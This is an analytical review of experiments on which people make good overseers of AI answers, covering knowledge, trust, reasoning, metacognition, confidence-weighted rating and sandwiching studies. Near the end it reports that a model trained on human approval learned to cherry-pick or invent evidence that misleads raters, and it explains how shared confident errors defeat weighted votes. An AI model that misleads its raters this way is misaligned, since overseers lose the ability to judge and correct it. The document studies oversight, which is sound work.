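These findings could be consistent if an overseer needs a certain amount of knowledge but benefits little from more. An employer would then use a knowledge test to exclude people who know too little, and rank the rest by other qualities. If this is right, the share of errors overseers catch should rise steeply with knowledge and then level off. If it keeps rising, the employer should prefer the most knowledgeable candidate.

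The evidence is mixed on whether domain knowledge is a minimum requirement, beyond which more of it adds little. Yu and colleagues grouped their results by the radiologists' error without AI. From the most accurate group to the least, the average error with AI was 8.0, 8.6, 10.2, 12.0 and 14.9. The differences are smaller among the better radiologists, as the minimum-requirement idea predicts, but these figures mostly come from cases in which the AI was roughly right. Dratsch and colleagues found the opposite pattern when the AI's advice was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists did only 5 percentage points better than inexperienced ones, while very experienced radiologists did 21 points better than moderately experienced ones. If experience stops helping beyond some level, most of those radiologists hadn't reached it.

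None of these studies was designed to test the idea. They compared job titles or years of experience, which are rough substitutes for knowledge. Nearly everyone in them had medical training, and a study can't find the minimum if all its participants are above it. Small samples are another problem. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared intermediate and senior physicians, but its 42 participants were too few to establish whether seniority affected how much they gained from AI.

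A proper test would include people ranging from laypeople to specialists, measure their knowledge with a separate exam, and have them all review the same answers, with enough right and wrong ones to calculate a d′ for each person. The study would have to be large. Suppose it compares three levels of knowledge, with 100 people at each level, and everyone reviews 40 wrong answers. The goal is to estimate how much less catch rates improve from the middle level to the top than from the bottom to the middle. If the true catch rates of people at the same level have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the estimate would be accurate to within about 8 points either way. With nine people at each level, the margin would be about 27 points.

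Researchers would also have to repeat the test with different AI systems, because the minimum probably rises as AI improves. A medical student can see a weak system's mistakes, but a strong system may make only mistakes that a specialist would notice. Even among specialists, experience leaves much unexplained. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study got more than half of their ratings wrong when the advice was wrong, and Yu and colleagues couldn't predict from their radiologists' backgrounds whom the AI would help. They suggest studying cognitive abilities and how people make decisions next.

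## Reasoning ability, willingness to think, trust in AI and perspective-taking

General abilities and attitudes would be convenient criteria for choosing overseers, because a recruiter could measure them in a few minutes and wouldn't need a new test for every subject. The most detailed evidence on them comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on reasoning puzzles, most of them with access to an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others.

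### An assistant that was wrong half the time

The puzzles were reworded items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

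In the first experiment, 359 people came to a university laboratory and solved seven such puzzles. A third worked alone, and the rest could open a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they liked. On each puzzle, a hidden instruction made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short, confident explanation.

Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Both figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

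Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% figure probably overstates how much people surrendered. The assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and participants who worked alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some participants who gave the assistant's wrong answer would have given it without the advice, and the experiment didn't record what they thought before they opened the chat. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the wrong advice did harm.

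After the puzzles, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI and five about their need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. The table shows how the odds of three outcomes changed with each additional standard deviation of a trait.

| Trait (one standard deviation higher) | Opening the chat | Following wrong advice after opening it | Solving the puzzle when the assistant was set to be wrong |
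|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | × 1.64 | × 3.47 | × 0.36 |
| Fluid intelligence | × 0.70 (not significant) | × 0.23 | × 1.96 |
| Need for cognition | × 0.65 | × 0.74 (not significant) | × 1.86 |

These are large effects. If a participant follows wrong advice 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), a participant with more trust in AI would have 3.47 times those odds, a rate of 93%, and one with higher fluid intelligence would have 0.23 times those odds, a rate of 48%.

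Need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking, had a different pattern. People who enjoy thinking solved more puzzles when the assistant was wrong, but they weren't reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer once they had seen it. This last estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.51), so a considerable protective effect remains possible. People who enjoy thinking also opened the chat less often, which is sensible for a student but doesn't help an overseer, who has to read the AI's answer to judge it.

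When Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, they did find an effect of need for cognition. Among people who had opened the chat and received a wrong answer, a one standard deviation increase in need for cognition roughly halved the odds of following that answer rather than replacing it with the right one (odds ratio 0.46). Fluid intelligence reduced them more (0.37), and trust in AI more than quadrupled them (4.36). But replacing the wrong answer with the right one required people to solve the puzzle as well as doubt the advice, whereas a rater only has to doubt it.

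### How well participants told right advice from wrong

In the first experiment, participants rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they saw and 7.3% of the right ones. Their d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, was about 0.62, well below the 1.96 of the invented overseer Ana. Even if people who behaved like this always found the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, they would improve on an assistant only if it were right less than about 73% of the time.

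The real limit is lower, because people who reject a wrong answer don't always find the right one. Across the three experiments, participants who saw a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time, replaced it with the right answer 19.7% of the time and replaced it with another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. So participants who rejected a wrong answer found the right one about 74% of the time. At that rate, the limit in the first experiment falls to about 67%.

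The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third, with 450 people, paid some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. The follow rates from all three experiments give these results, again on the assumption that every rejection of a wrong answer succeeds:

| Group | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | Overseer helps if the AI's accuracy is below |
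|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 73% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 | 56% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 | 46% |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 62% |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 84% |

People in a hurry couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, although some of their apparent rejections may have been cases where they ran out of time. People given a bonus and feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers as the comparison group and somewhat fewer right ones, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback.

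This result makes the findings about traits harder to interpret. When nothing depends on being right, a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking may partly measure who bothers to think. Someone who dislikes puzzles may still check an AI's work carefully if it is their job and they hear about their mistakes.

Wrong advice also lowered people's accuracy in experiments with questions that nobody could answer by reasoning. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and chose details that their AI system almost always got wrong. In one of their five experiments, people without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, and people who could consult it answered 10% correctly. When each right answer earned 10 cents and each wrong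 one cost 10 cents, accuracy among people who could consult the AI rose to 17%, and they consulted it somewhat less often.

In a further experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does for an overseer. The same stakes raised accuracy from 7% to 14%, so stakes can also make people more willing to reject advice they can't avoid seeing. But nearly all of the advice was wrong, so participants could have scored well by rejecting everything. The experiment therefore can't show whether stakes made anyone better at telling good advice from bad.

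### Does intelligence help when the AI is smarter?

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, fluid intelligence looks like the best candidate for a selection test, probably because the puzzles themselves tested reasoning. Someone who can work out that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 5 cents doesn't need a special talent for oversight to reject an answer of 10 cents. This advantage, like that of domain knowledge, shrinks as the AI's ability exceeds the overseer's by more.

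The assistant in these experiments was right half of the time by design, only slightly more often than participants who worked alone (46%). An overseer of a current system will more often face problems that they couldn't solve in a week. The wrong answers were also unusually easy for reflective people to catch, because each was a known trap that a second look could expose. Errors in a long proof or a large program may not seem tempting or suspicious to anyone. Because half of the advice was wrong, participants also had far more chances to notice a bad answer than most overseers get.

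In the second experiment, fluid intelligence didn't predict how often people followed the assistant (p = 0.48). This apparent evidence against intelligence is hard to interpret because the analysis combined right and wrong advice. Someone who followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones could have had the same overall rate as someone who couldn't tell them apart.

Intelligence could still help an overseer who can't solve the problem, since it also takes reasoning to follow a long argument and notice that a late step contradicts an early one. To test this, researchers would need problems that no participant can solve, with answers that contain flaws a careful reader can find. If fluid intelligence predicted d′ on those problems, selecting overseers for it would be reasonable. Until then, the claim that it helps people catch a stronger system's errors is extrapolated from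 puzzles that many participants could solve.

### Is trust in AI a fault?

Trust was the only trait that predicted following the assistant in both of the first two experiments. But participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, and someone who had just caught the assistant in a mistake would probably have reported less trust. Part of the association may therefore exist because catching errors lowered trust. A recruiter would have to measure trust before the work began, and might find it a much weaker predictor.

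Even if the effect is real, a distrustful overseer isn't necessarily good at telling right advice from wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (Swaroop et al., 2025) starts from the hypothesis that people with high trust accept too many wrong recommendations and people with low trust reject too many right ones. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, trusting people did have a larger gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice.

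Suppose trust changes only how much suspicion a person needs before rejecting an answer, and leaves d′ at 0.62. Two people each review 2,000 answers from a system that is 95% accurate. The first has the trust level at which people follow 93% of wrong advice, so she rejects about 7 of the 100 wrong answers and 33 of the 1,900 right ones. The second has trust two standard deviations lower and follows 54% of wrong advice, so he rejects about 46 of the wrong answers and 450 of the right ones. He is the better choice only when accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, and a manager could get much the same result by telling the first reviewer to be stricter.

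Trust is also a poor trait to select for because it can change within an hour. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. In the third experiment, the last conversation was about the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer.

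Among participants who learned the correct answer after every conversation, the model changed 67% of minds if it had been right in all of the previous four conversations and 21% if it had been wrong in all of them. Among those who received no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance. People adjusted their trust sensibly when they learned how the model had done, but hardly changed it otherwise. So an overseer's trust in AI when interviewed may matter less than whether someone later tells them which answers were wrong.

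### Enjoying thought and keeping an open mind

Earlier research makes need for cognition look more promising than Shaw and Nave's first experiment does. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites four studies in which people with a higher need for cognition tended to rely less on incorrect AI recommendations. But *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment with a hard task that found no sign of an effect on overreliance, possibly because nearly everyone overrelies on AI when a task is too difficult for them. If so, the trait would be less useful for selecting overseers of stronger systems, since those overseers face hard tasks.

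In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants completed a questionnaire with ten subscales about susceptibility to persuasion. Need for cognition had a small effect: the language model changed people's answers 3.9 percentage points less often for each standard deviation increase. After correction for testing multiple subscales, need for cognition was the only one significantly associated with changes in confidence. None was significantly associated with changes of answer, though need for cognition came close (p = 0.054).

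So a person one standard deviation above the average would change their answer about 8 points less often than a person one standard deviation below it. By comparison, feedback cut the success of the consistently wrong model by 27 points, from 48% to 21%. The analysis also combined conversations where the model argued for the truth with ones where it argued for a falsehood, so people who enjoy thinking may have seen through bad arguments, or they may just have been harder to persuade in general.

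People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but the model persuaded them just as often. Jones and colleagues suggest that willingness to think carefully about an argument may protect against persuasion better than expertise does. Their participants were mostly undergraduates, though, and only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the result is weak evidence about real specialists.

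Need for cognition doesn't consistently predict whether people turn to AI in the first place, either. It did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, but in their second the relationship was weaker and not significant (p = 0.10). *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports no relationship (p = 0.50), but found that people with a favorable attitude toward AI used it more.

#### Open-mindedness and personality

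An overseer plausibly needs to be willing to change their mind, a disposition researchers have linked to accurate forecasting. The evidence on whether it helps people oversee AI is thin and confusing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. They also completed a scale of actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to look for evidence against one's own view and take it seriously. In the paper's statistical model, people with higher scores were less likely to judge the AI's work correctly (odds ratio 0.72).

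This surprising finding may come from a coding error. The model's accuracy estimate is lowest for the experimental group that had the highest accuracy in the raw data. The model also puts accuracy higher on tasks with errors, whereas the raw figures put it lower. Accidentally coding right judgments as wrong ones would explain both contradictions. In that case, open-mindedness would turn out to help, and the weak positive result for need for cognition in the same model would become negative. Neither result is reliable enough to guide hiring decisions.

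Shaw and Nave measured the need for cognitive closure, a desire for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity, which is close to the opposite of open-mindedness. In their first experiment, people who scored a standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of adopting the assistant's answers (odds ratio 2.11). This link was only just significant (p = 0.036) in a study that tested many relationships, and the trait didn't affect accuracy. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Jones and colleagues measured intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one may be wrong. Humility might make an overseer check answers more carefully, or it might make them defer to an AI that sounds confident.

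A questionnaire about behavior with AI may identify good overseers better than one about general personality. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) presents a 13-item scale developed over six studies with 1,341 people. The scale measures how much people verify what an AI says, want to understand how such systems work and reflect on the consequences of relying on them. People with higher scores checked claims more often and in more ways, and fact-checked a chatbot's statements more accurately.

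Verifying claims is closer to an overseer's job than resisting persuasion. But job applicants, unlike research participants, would have an obvious reason to exaggerate how carefully they verify things. The scale also correlated with two broad personality traits, openness to experience and extraversion. This doesn't show that open or extraverted people are better fact-checkers, because a personality trait and fact-checking skill can each correlate with the scale without correlating with each other. An employer could test whether candidates check claims by giving them some to check.

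### Perspective-taking and the skill of working with AI

The traits discussed so far might protect people from bad advice. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) asked who benefits most from working with AI. In their data, 667 people answered reasoning questions, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, the questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 56% right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%.

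Raw scores are a poor measure of what a person gains from AI, because a person may happen to get harder questions in one part of the study than in the other. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a family of models that test designers use to estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty together. In its simplest form, with P as the chance of a right answer, such a model is

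log[P ÷ (1 − P)] = ability − difficulty

Each person gets two ability scores, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Suppose someone scores 0 alone and 1 with AI. Using AI then raises their chance of a right answer from 50% to 73% on a question of difficulty 0, and from 12% to 27% on a question of difficulty 2. The gap between the two scores is the same in both cases, so the researchers can compare people who faced different questions.

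By these estimates, GPT-4o improved people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23, even though Llama was less accurate than the people who used it. People who did better alone also did better with AI, though weaker people gained more. Still, ability alone and ability with AI were distinct enough to be estimated separately, so a test of solo performance would miss part of what makes someone good at working with AI.

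Riedl and Weidmann found that theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else knows, believes or wants, predicted how well people performed with AI but not how well they performed alone. Some participants typed "Help me answer this question" without including the question, while others told the model what they found difficult and how simple an explanation they needed. How well the same person did this also varied from moment to moment, and the quality of the AI's replies varied with it.

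The statistical support is weaker than the summary suggests. A later version, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), reports that the pattern "replicates exactly", but the estimate is 0.50 with a 95% credible interval from −0.49 to 1.51, which is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. The same version reports that people with zero theory of mind on its scale got no measurable benefit from AI, based on an estimate of −0.07 with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70. If these are log-odds, as in the equation above, the upper end would raise a 50% chance of success to 67%, so the interval doesn't rule out a meaningful benefit.

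### Is getting good answers the same skill as noticing bad ones?

Riedl explained the result to Northeastern University by saying that people with better theory of mind write better prompts, and "that makes the AI write a better answer". This explanation has little to do with catching errors. The 2026 version supports it, because theory of mind predicted the quality of the AI's responses, while solo ability did not.

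Two hypothetical users believe everything an AI tells them. One explains her problems clearly and gets right answers 85% of the time. The other writes vague requests and gets them 70% of the time. Riedl and Weidmann's model would assign the first a much higher ability to work with AI, which would be correct for most purposes. But neither user has ever caught a mistake, and both have a d′ of 0. Skill at writing prompts doesn't help a rater who has to pick the better of two finished answers.

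When an overseer can question the system, a good question can expose an error. A doctor who asks herself what information the AI has may realize that it wasn't given yesterday's blood test. A programmer may realize that he has revealed which design he prefers, so the AI's agreement is little evidence that the design is better. Irving and Askell's second debate, in which the judge could ask questions, went better than their first. If perspective-taking helps people choose such questions, it is useful for oversight as well as for prompting.

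Skill at perspective-taking could also mislead overseers. People learn to infer what others think by dealing with other people, and they may expect an AI with one ability to have the others that usually accompany it in a person. An overseer needs an accurate picture of what the particular system gets wrong, and a talent for understanding colleagues may or may not help to form one.

An experiment could separate the skill of working with an AI from the skill of judging its answers by giving each task to a different person. The first would discuss a problem with the AI, and the second would read the conversation and decide whether to accept the final answer. Both would take a theory of mind test beforehand, so that the researchers didn't have to infer this ability from the prompts. If the first person's score predicted how often the AI was right, but the second person's score didn't predict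 how well they told right answers from wrong ones (d′), theory of mind would be a reason to choose someone to use an AI system, but not to judge its answers.

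## Knowing the limits of one's own judgment

An overseer who disagrees with an AI system has to judge which of them is more likely to be wrong, and that takes some knowledge of their own reliability. Psychologists measure this self-knowledge by asking people how confident they are in each answer and comparing their confidence with their accuracy. Calibration is how well the two match, so a well-calibrated person is right on 70% of the answers they are 70% sure of. Metacognitive sensitivity is the tendency to be more confident when right than when wrong, whatever one's average confidence.

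A person can be perfectly calibrated and have no sensitivity. If someone is right 70% of the time and says "70%" after every answer, their ratings match their accuracy but don't show which answers to doubt.

Suppose two overseers, Dana and Eli, each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are 90% sure of half their answers and 50% sure of the rest.

| | Right when 90% sure (of 50) | Right when 50% sure (of 50) | Total right | Average confidence | Sensitivity |
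|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 45 | 25 | 70 | 70% | 0.74 |
| Eli | 35 | 35 | 70 | 70% | 0.50 |

The last column applies Steyvers and colleagues' discrimination score, in which 0.5 is guessing, to people's confidence in their own answers.

Now both get advice from a system that is right on 80% of such questions and whose errors are independent of theirs. They keep their own answer when they are 90% sure and take the system's answer otherwise. Dana gets 85 answers right, five more than the system alone, and Eli gets 75, five fewer. Dana overrides the system 13 times and is right 9 of those times. Eli overrides it 19 times and is right 7 of those times.

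When an overseer and a system disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If c is the overseer's chance of being right on that question and p is the system's, and their errors are independent, then

odds that the overseer is right = c(1 − p) ÷ [(1 − c)p]

These odds favor the overseer only when c is greater than p, so Dana improves on any system that is less than 90% accurate. To improve on one that is 95% accurate, she would have to find some answers on which she is right more than 95% of the time.

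Calibration matters too, because someone who feels 97% sure but is right only 85% of the time will wrongly believe she has cleared that bar. But a manager who has measured her overconfidence can tell her to defer unless she is practically certain. An instruction like that would not help Eli, because his confidence is unrelated to whether he is right.

### Confidence and the use of advice

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reviews earlier research showing that people ask others for less advice when they are confident in their own ability, and for more when they think the advisor is an expert. Some of the research on AI suggests that how much people rely on a system depends more on their confidence in themselves than on their confidence in the system.

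They found both effects in their own first study, which asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event, with the option of seeing a plan written by GPT-4. Participants asked to see it in 81% of cases. Each additional standard deviation of confidence in their own planning divided the odds of asking by about five, and each one of confidence in the AI multiplied the odds by about five. Among those who asked, more self-confident participants also copied less of the plan.

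Relying on advice when in doubt is a good policy if people doubt themselves where they are likely to be wrong. To test whether people checked the AI's plans, the researchers removed an important step from each one. The missing step appeared in 30% of plans people wrote without advice but in only 15% of those they wrote after asking for it. Self-confidence didn't predict who included it. But in a second study, where the researchers removed three steps from each plan, more confident people included somewhat more of them. Confidence therefore seems to reflect competence to some extent, at least on a task as familiar as planning a party.

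### What AI help does to self-knowledge

People who choose to take advice may differ from those who don't, so in the second study Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose which of 300 participants would receive it. Receiving advice increased people's confidence in the AI. The researchers conclude that it also increased their self-confidence, but the evidence for this is weak. Average self-confidence after the task did not differ between the groups (p = 0.999), although self-confidence before the task predicted self-confidence afterward slightly less strongly among people who received advice (a slope of 0.68 instead of 0.79). This could happen if advice reassured people who doubted themselves and made the most confident a little less sure. When everyone later planned another event without help, earlier advice made no difference to their self-confidence.

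Advice had a much larger effect on confidence in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, where the AI system was nearly always wrong. With access to AI, the share of questions that participants declined to answer fell from 36% to 6% in one experiment and from 44% to 3% in another.

In the experiment where access to AI lowered accuracy from 28% to 10%, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. The average rating was 30 without AI, which was close to their actual accuracy, and 76 with it.

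For the participants who stood to win or lose 10 cents on each answer, declining cost nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than even chance of being right. Those with AI still declined only 2% of the questions and lost an estimated 6.4 cents per question on average, compared with about 1.3 cents for those without AI. In the next experiment, where every question came with a reminder of the stakes, participants with AI declined 8% of the questions and those without it declined 41%.

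The experiments show that people can become confident simply because they have been given an answer. They don't show that people are generally too confident in AI advice, because newer models often got most of these film questions right, and an answer from a reliable system is a good reason to stop saying "I don't know". An overseer can say "I don't know" by referring a case to someone else. If AI advice also makes overseers less likely to refer cases, the ones that most need a specialist may never reach one.

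In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked whether people who work with AI know how well they are doing. In their first study, 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. On average, they got 13.0 right but believed they had gotten 16.5. ChatGPT alone got 13.7.

In the second study, with 452 people, the group that worked without AI overestimated its score by 3.9 problems and the group with AI by 3.8, so the AI does not seem to explain this inflated self-assessment. Sensitivity was also nearly the same, at 0.61 without AI and 0.62 with it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise reports no significant difference in sensitivity between people who had used AI (0.70) and a control group (0.75), though each person's score came from a test of only six questions.

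There is little evidence that AI help makes people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but they are bad at it to begin with. In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, people who used AI reported an average confidence of 86 out of 100 in their right answers and 83 in their wrong ones.

In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more (correlations of about 0.2). In the second study, they also had lower sensitivity. People who overrate themselves would also inflate these ratings, so real technical knowledge may not have the same effect. The finding still matters to employers who ask candidates how well they understand AI, because the answers are self-ratings too.

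### Do people who overrate themselves reject good advice?

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) argues that overestimating their own competence makes people rely too little on AI. In the experiment, 249 people answered logic questions, saw advice from a system that was right about two-thirds of the time, and could then change their answers. After the first six questions, they estimated how many they had gotten right.

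| Self-assessment | Switched when the AI disagreed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 32% | 45% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% |
| Too low | 50% | 72% |

The explanation is plausible, but the way the researchers formed the groups could have produced much of this pattern. They counted people as overestimating themselves if their guess was higher than their score on the same six questions, so anyone who scored badly was likely to end up in that group. Suppose everyone had the same 57% chance of getting each question right, about the average in the experiment, and everyone guessed they had gotten four right. By luck alone, the "overestimators" would average 41% and the "underestimators" 86%, a wider gap than the real one. Switching also tended to raise scores, since the AI was usually right. So people who happened to switch less would score worse and look more overconfident, even if overconfidence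 hadn't affected their choices.

The same problem affects the second half of the experiment, in which some participants took a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. Afterward, accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among people who had overestimated themselves and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves. He et al. suggest that the tutorial gave the second group an illusion of superiority over the AI. But unusually high and low scores tend to move back toward the average even without a tutorial. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to compare these changes with those of similar people who didn't take the tutorial.

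A better test would measure overconfidence on one set of questions and reliance on another. Until someone does that, the experiment is weak evidence that an employer should reject overconfident candidates.

### Is self-knowledge a stable trait?

A selection test for metacognitive sensitivity would be useful only if people who score well once also score well later, and on other kinds of questions. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) examined 17 ways of scoring this ability. All were very consistent between two halves of the same data, but most were inconsistent for the same people on different occasions.

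Short tests are especially noisy. Rahnev made 2% of people's confidence ratings less informative and measured how far the scores fell. The average fall was about as large as the scores' normal random variation with 400 questions, but only about a third as large with 50, so a real difference between two candidates could easily go undetected on a short test. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, analyzed data from 6,912 people and concluded that researchers often use too few questions for reliable scores.

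Skill at the task complicates the measurement further. People guess more often on tasks they find hard, and nobody can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so sensitivity falls as questions get harder. Psychologists try to correct for this by dividing a person's sensitivity by the highest value their performance would allow, a ratio called metacognitive efficiency. But Guggenmos found that none of the measures in use was independent of performance. Overseers of stronger systems face many questions on which their own answer would be a guess, and they may have little sense of when they are right on those questions, even if they did well on an easier test.

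#### From one subject to another

Studies disagree about whether people who know their limits in one task also know them in another. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* (Lee, Ruby and colleagues, 2018) describes one experiment that found a correlation between vision and memory tasks and another that didn't. The paper suggests that question format may explain the difference, since the experiment that found a correlation used a choice between two options in both tasks. If so, a test in which candidates pick the better of two answers may not predict how well they know their limits when they have to accept or reject a single one.

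Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, gave 181 young adults four tasks with 40 questions each: remembering word pairs, answering general knowledge questions, judging which of two circles contained more dots, and adding numbers while keeping letters in mind. In a statistical model that allowed for measurement noise, the correlations in metacognitive efficiency between tasks ranged from 0.28 to 0.69, and five of the six were distinguishable from zero. This suggests that the ability to judge one's own performance is partly general. However, the correlations between people's individual scores on different tasks were only 0.05 to 0.25.

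The higher figures are useful to a psychologist studying how the mind works, but a recruiter has only the individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve and the recruiter hires the top fifth of candidates on one task, a correlation of 0.25 means those hired will average only 0.35 standard deviations above the mean on the other task. With a correlation of 0.05, they will average 0.07 standard deviations above it.

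A longer test would give more reliable scores. The correlation between general knowledge and dots was 0.69 in the model and 0.21 between individual scores. If both tests were equally noisy, each had a reliability of about 0.21 ÷ 0.69, or 0.3, where 1 means a perfectly repeatable score. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 370 questions, but the model's estimate is imprecise, so the true number could be from about 110 to 560. Judging a pair of circles takes seconds, but if a candidate needs five minutes to review an AI's answer, 370 answers would take about 30 hours.

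Average confidence carries over between tasks more clearly. In the study by Mazancieux and colleagues, correlations between tasks ranged from 0.19 to 0.39. *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* also reports a close correlation, in an experiment that adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 72% of the time. *Intention offloading* reports that people who were less confident in a visual task set more reminders for themselves in a memory task.

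An employer could therefore probably predict which candidates will feel sure of themselves. But this is less useful to know, because confidence indicates how often someone will overrule an AI, not whether they will do so in the right cases. None of these studies of stability asked people to judge an AI's answers.

### Weighting verdicts by confidence

Even if employers can't select for self-knowledge, developers may be able to use what raters know about their own reliability. AISI asks whether giving more weight to verdicts that raters are confident about, or to raters who are better calibrated, could improve training. It cites an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues (2010), in which pairs of people looked for a faint visual target and talked it over when they disagreed. Pairs of similar ability did better than either member alone, apparently because they told each other how sure they were.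 When one member was much worse than the other, the pair did worse than its better member alone.

If raters are well calibrated and make their errors independently, the best way to combine their judgments is to turn each person's confidence into odds and multiply them. Suppose two raters are each 60% sure that an answer is right, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and a third is 90% sure that it is wrong, which is odds of 9 to 1. A simple vote would approve the answer. Multiplying the odds gives more weight to the third rater, who may have found an error that the others missed, and the result is odds of 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, that the answer is wrong.

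The method fails when confident people share an error. Suppose ten raters review an answer that is wrong but cites some convincing evidence. Four are persuaded by the evidence and are 90% sure that the answer is right. The other six are 60% sure that it is wrong. A simple vote correctly rejects the answer by six to four, but weighting the votes by confidence gives odds of 9⁴ ÷ 1.5⁶, or about 576 to 1, that it is right.

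Treating the four persuaded raters as independent mistakenly counts the same evidence four times. If they were counted as one, the odds that the answer is wrong would be about 1.3 to 1. But a developer who sees only the ratings can't tell whether the raters had separate reasons or were all misled by the same one.

If a developer pooled everyone's answers from the film experiments and weighted them in proportion to confidence, answers from people with access to the AI would count about 2.6 times as much as answers from people without it, though they were right only about a third as often. The failure would be milder on the logic problems, where the confidence ratings that Fernandes and colleagues recorded among AI users would give right answers only about 4% more weight than wrong ones.

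Training could make shared errors more common. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on human approval learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, which can mislead many raters in the same way. If confident verdicts are given more weight, training rewards falsehoods that make raters certain more than those that leave them in doubt.

Weighting raters by their past calibration avoids relying on how sure they feel about one answer, but it has two problems. A rater who says "70%" every time and is right 70% of the time would get full weight, even though their confidence is the same whether they are right or wrong. Developers can measure calibration only on questions with known answers, and raters who are well calibrated on those may still confidently make the same mistakes on harder ones.

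Before adopting either kind of weighting, a developer could try it on answers that experts have had time to check, including some with persuasive errors. If raters are more confident about the errors they miss than about the right answers they approve, a simple vote is safer.

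## How overseers check an answer, and why they miss errors

An overseer who can't judge an answer by reading it can still check it. To do so, they have to decide that the answer needs a closer look, think of ways it could be wrong, find evidence that would show whether it is, understand that evidence and act on it. An error can get past them at any of these steps.

### Deferring instead of checking

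In an early experiment, people appeared to be good at checking a model's answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, in which the AI system knows more than the participants but less than experts, whose answers are used to measure how well the participants supervised it. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. The other answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Both groups could chat with a language model that was often wrong.

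| | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 57% | 75% |
| Story questions | 49% | 59% | 77% |

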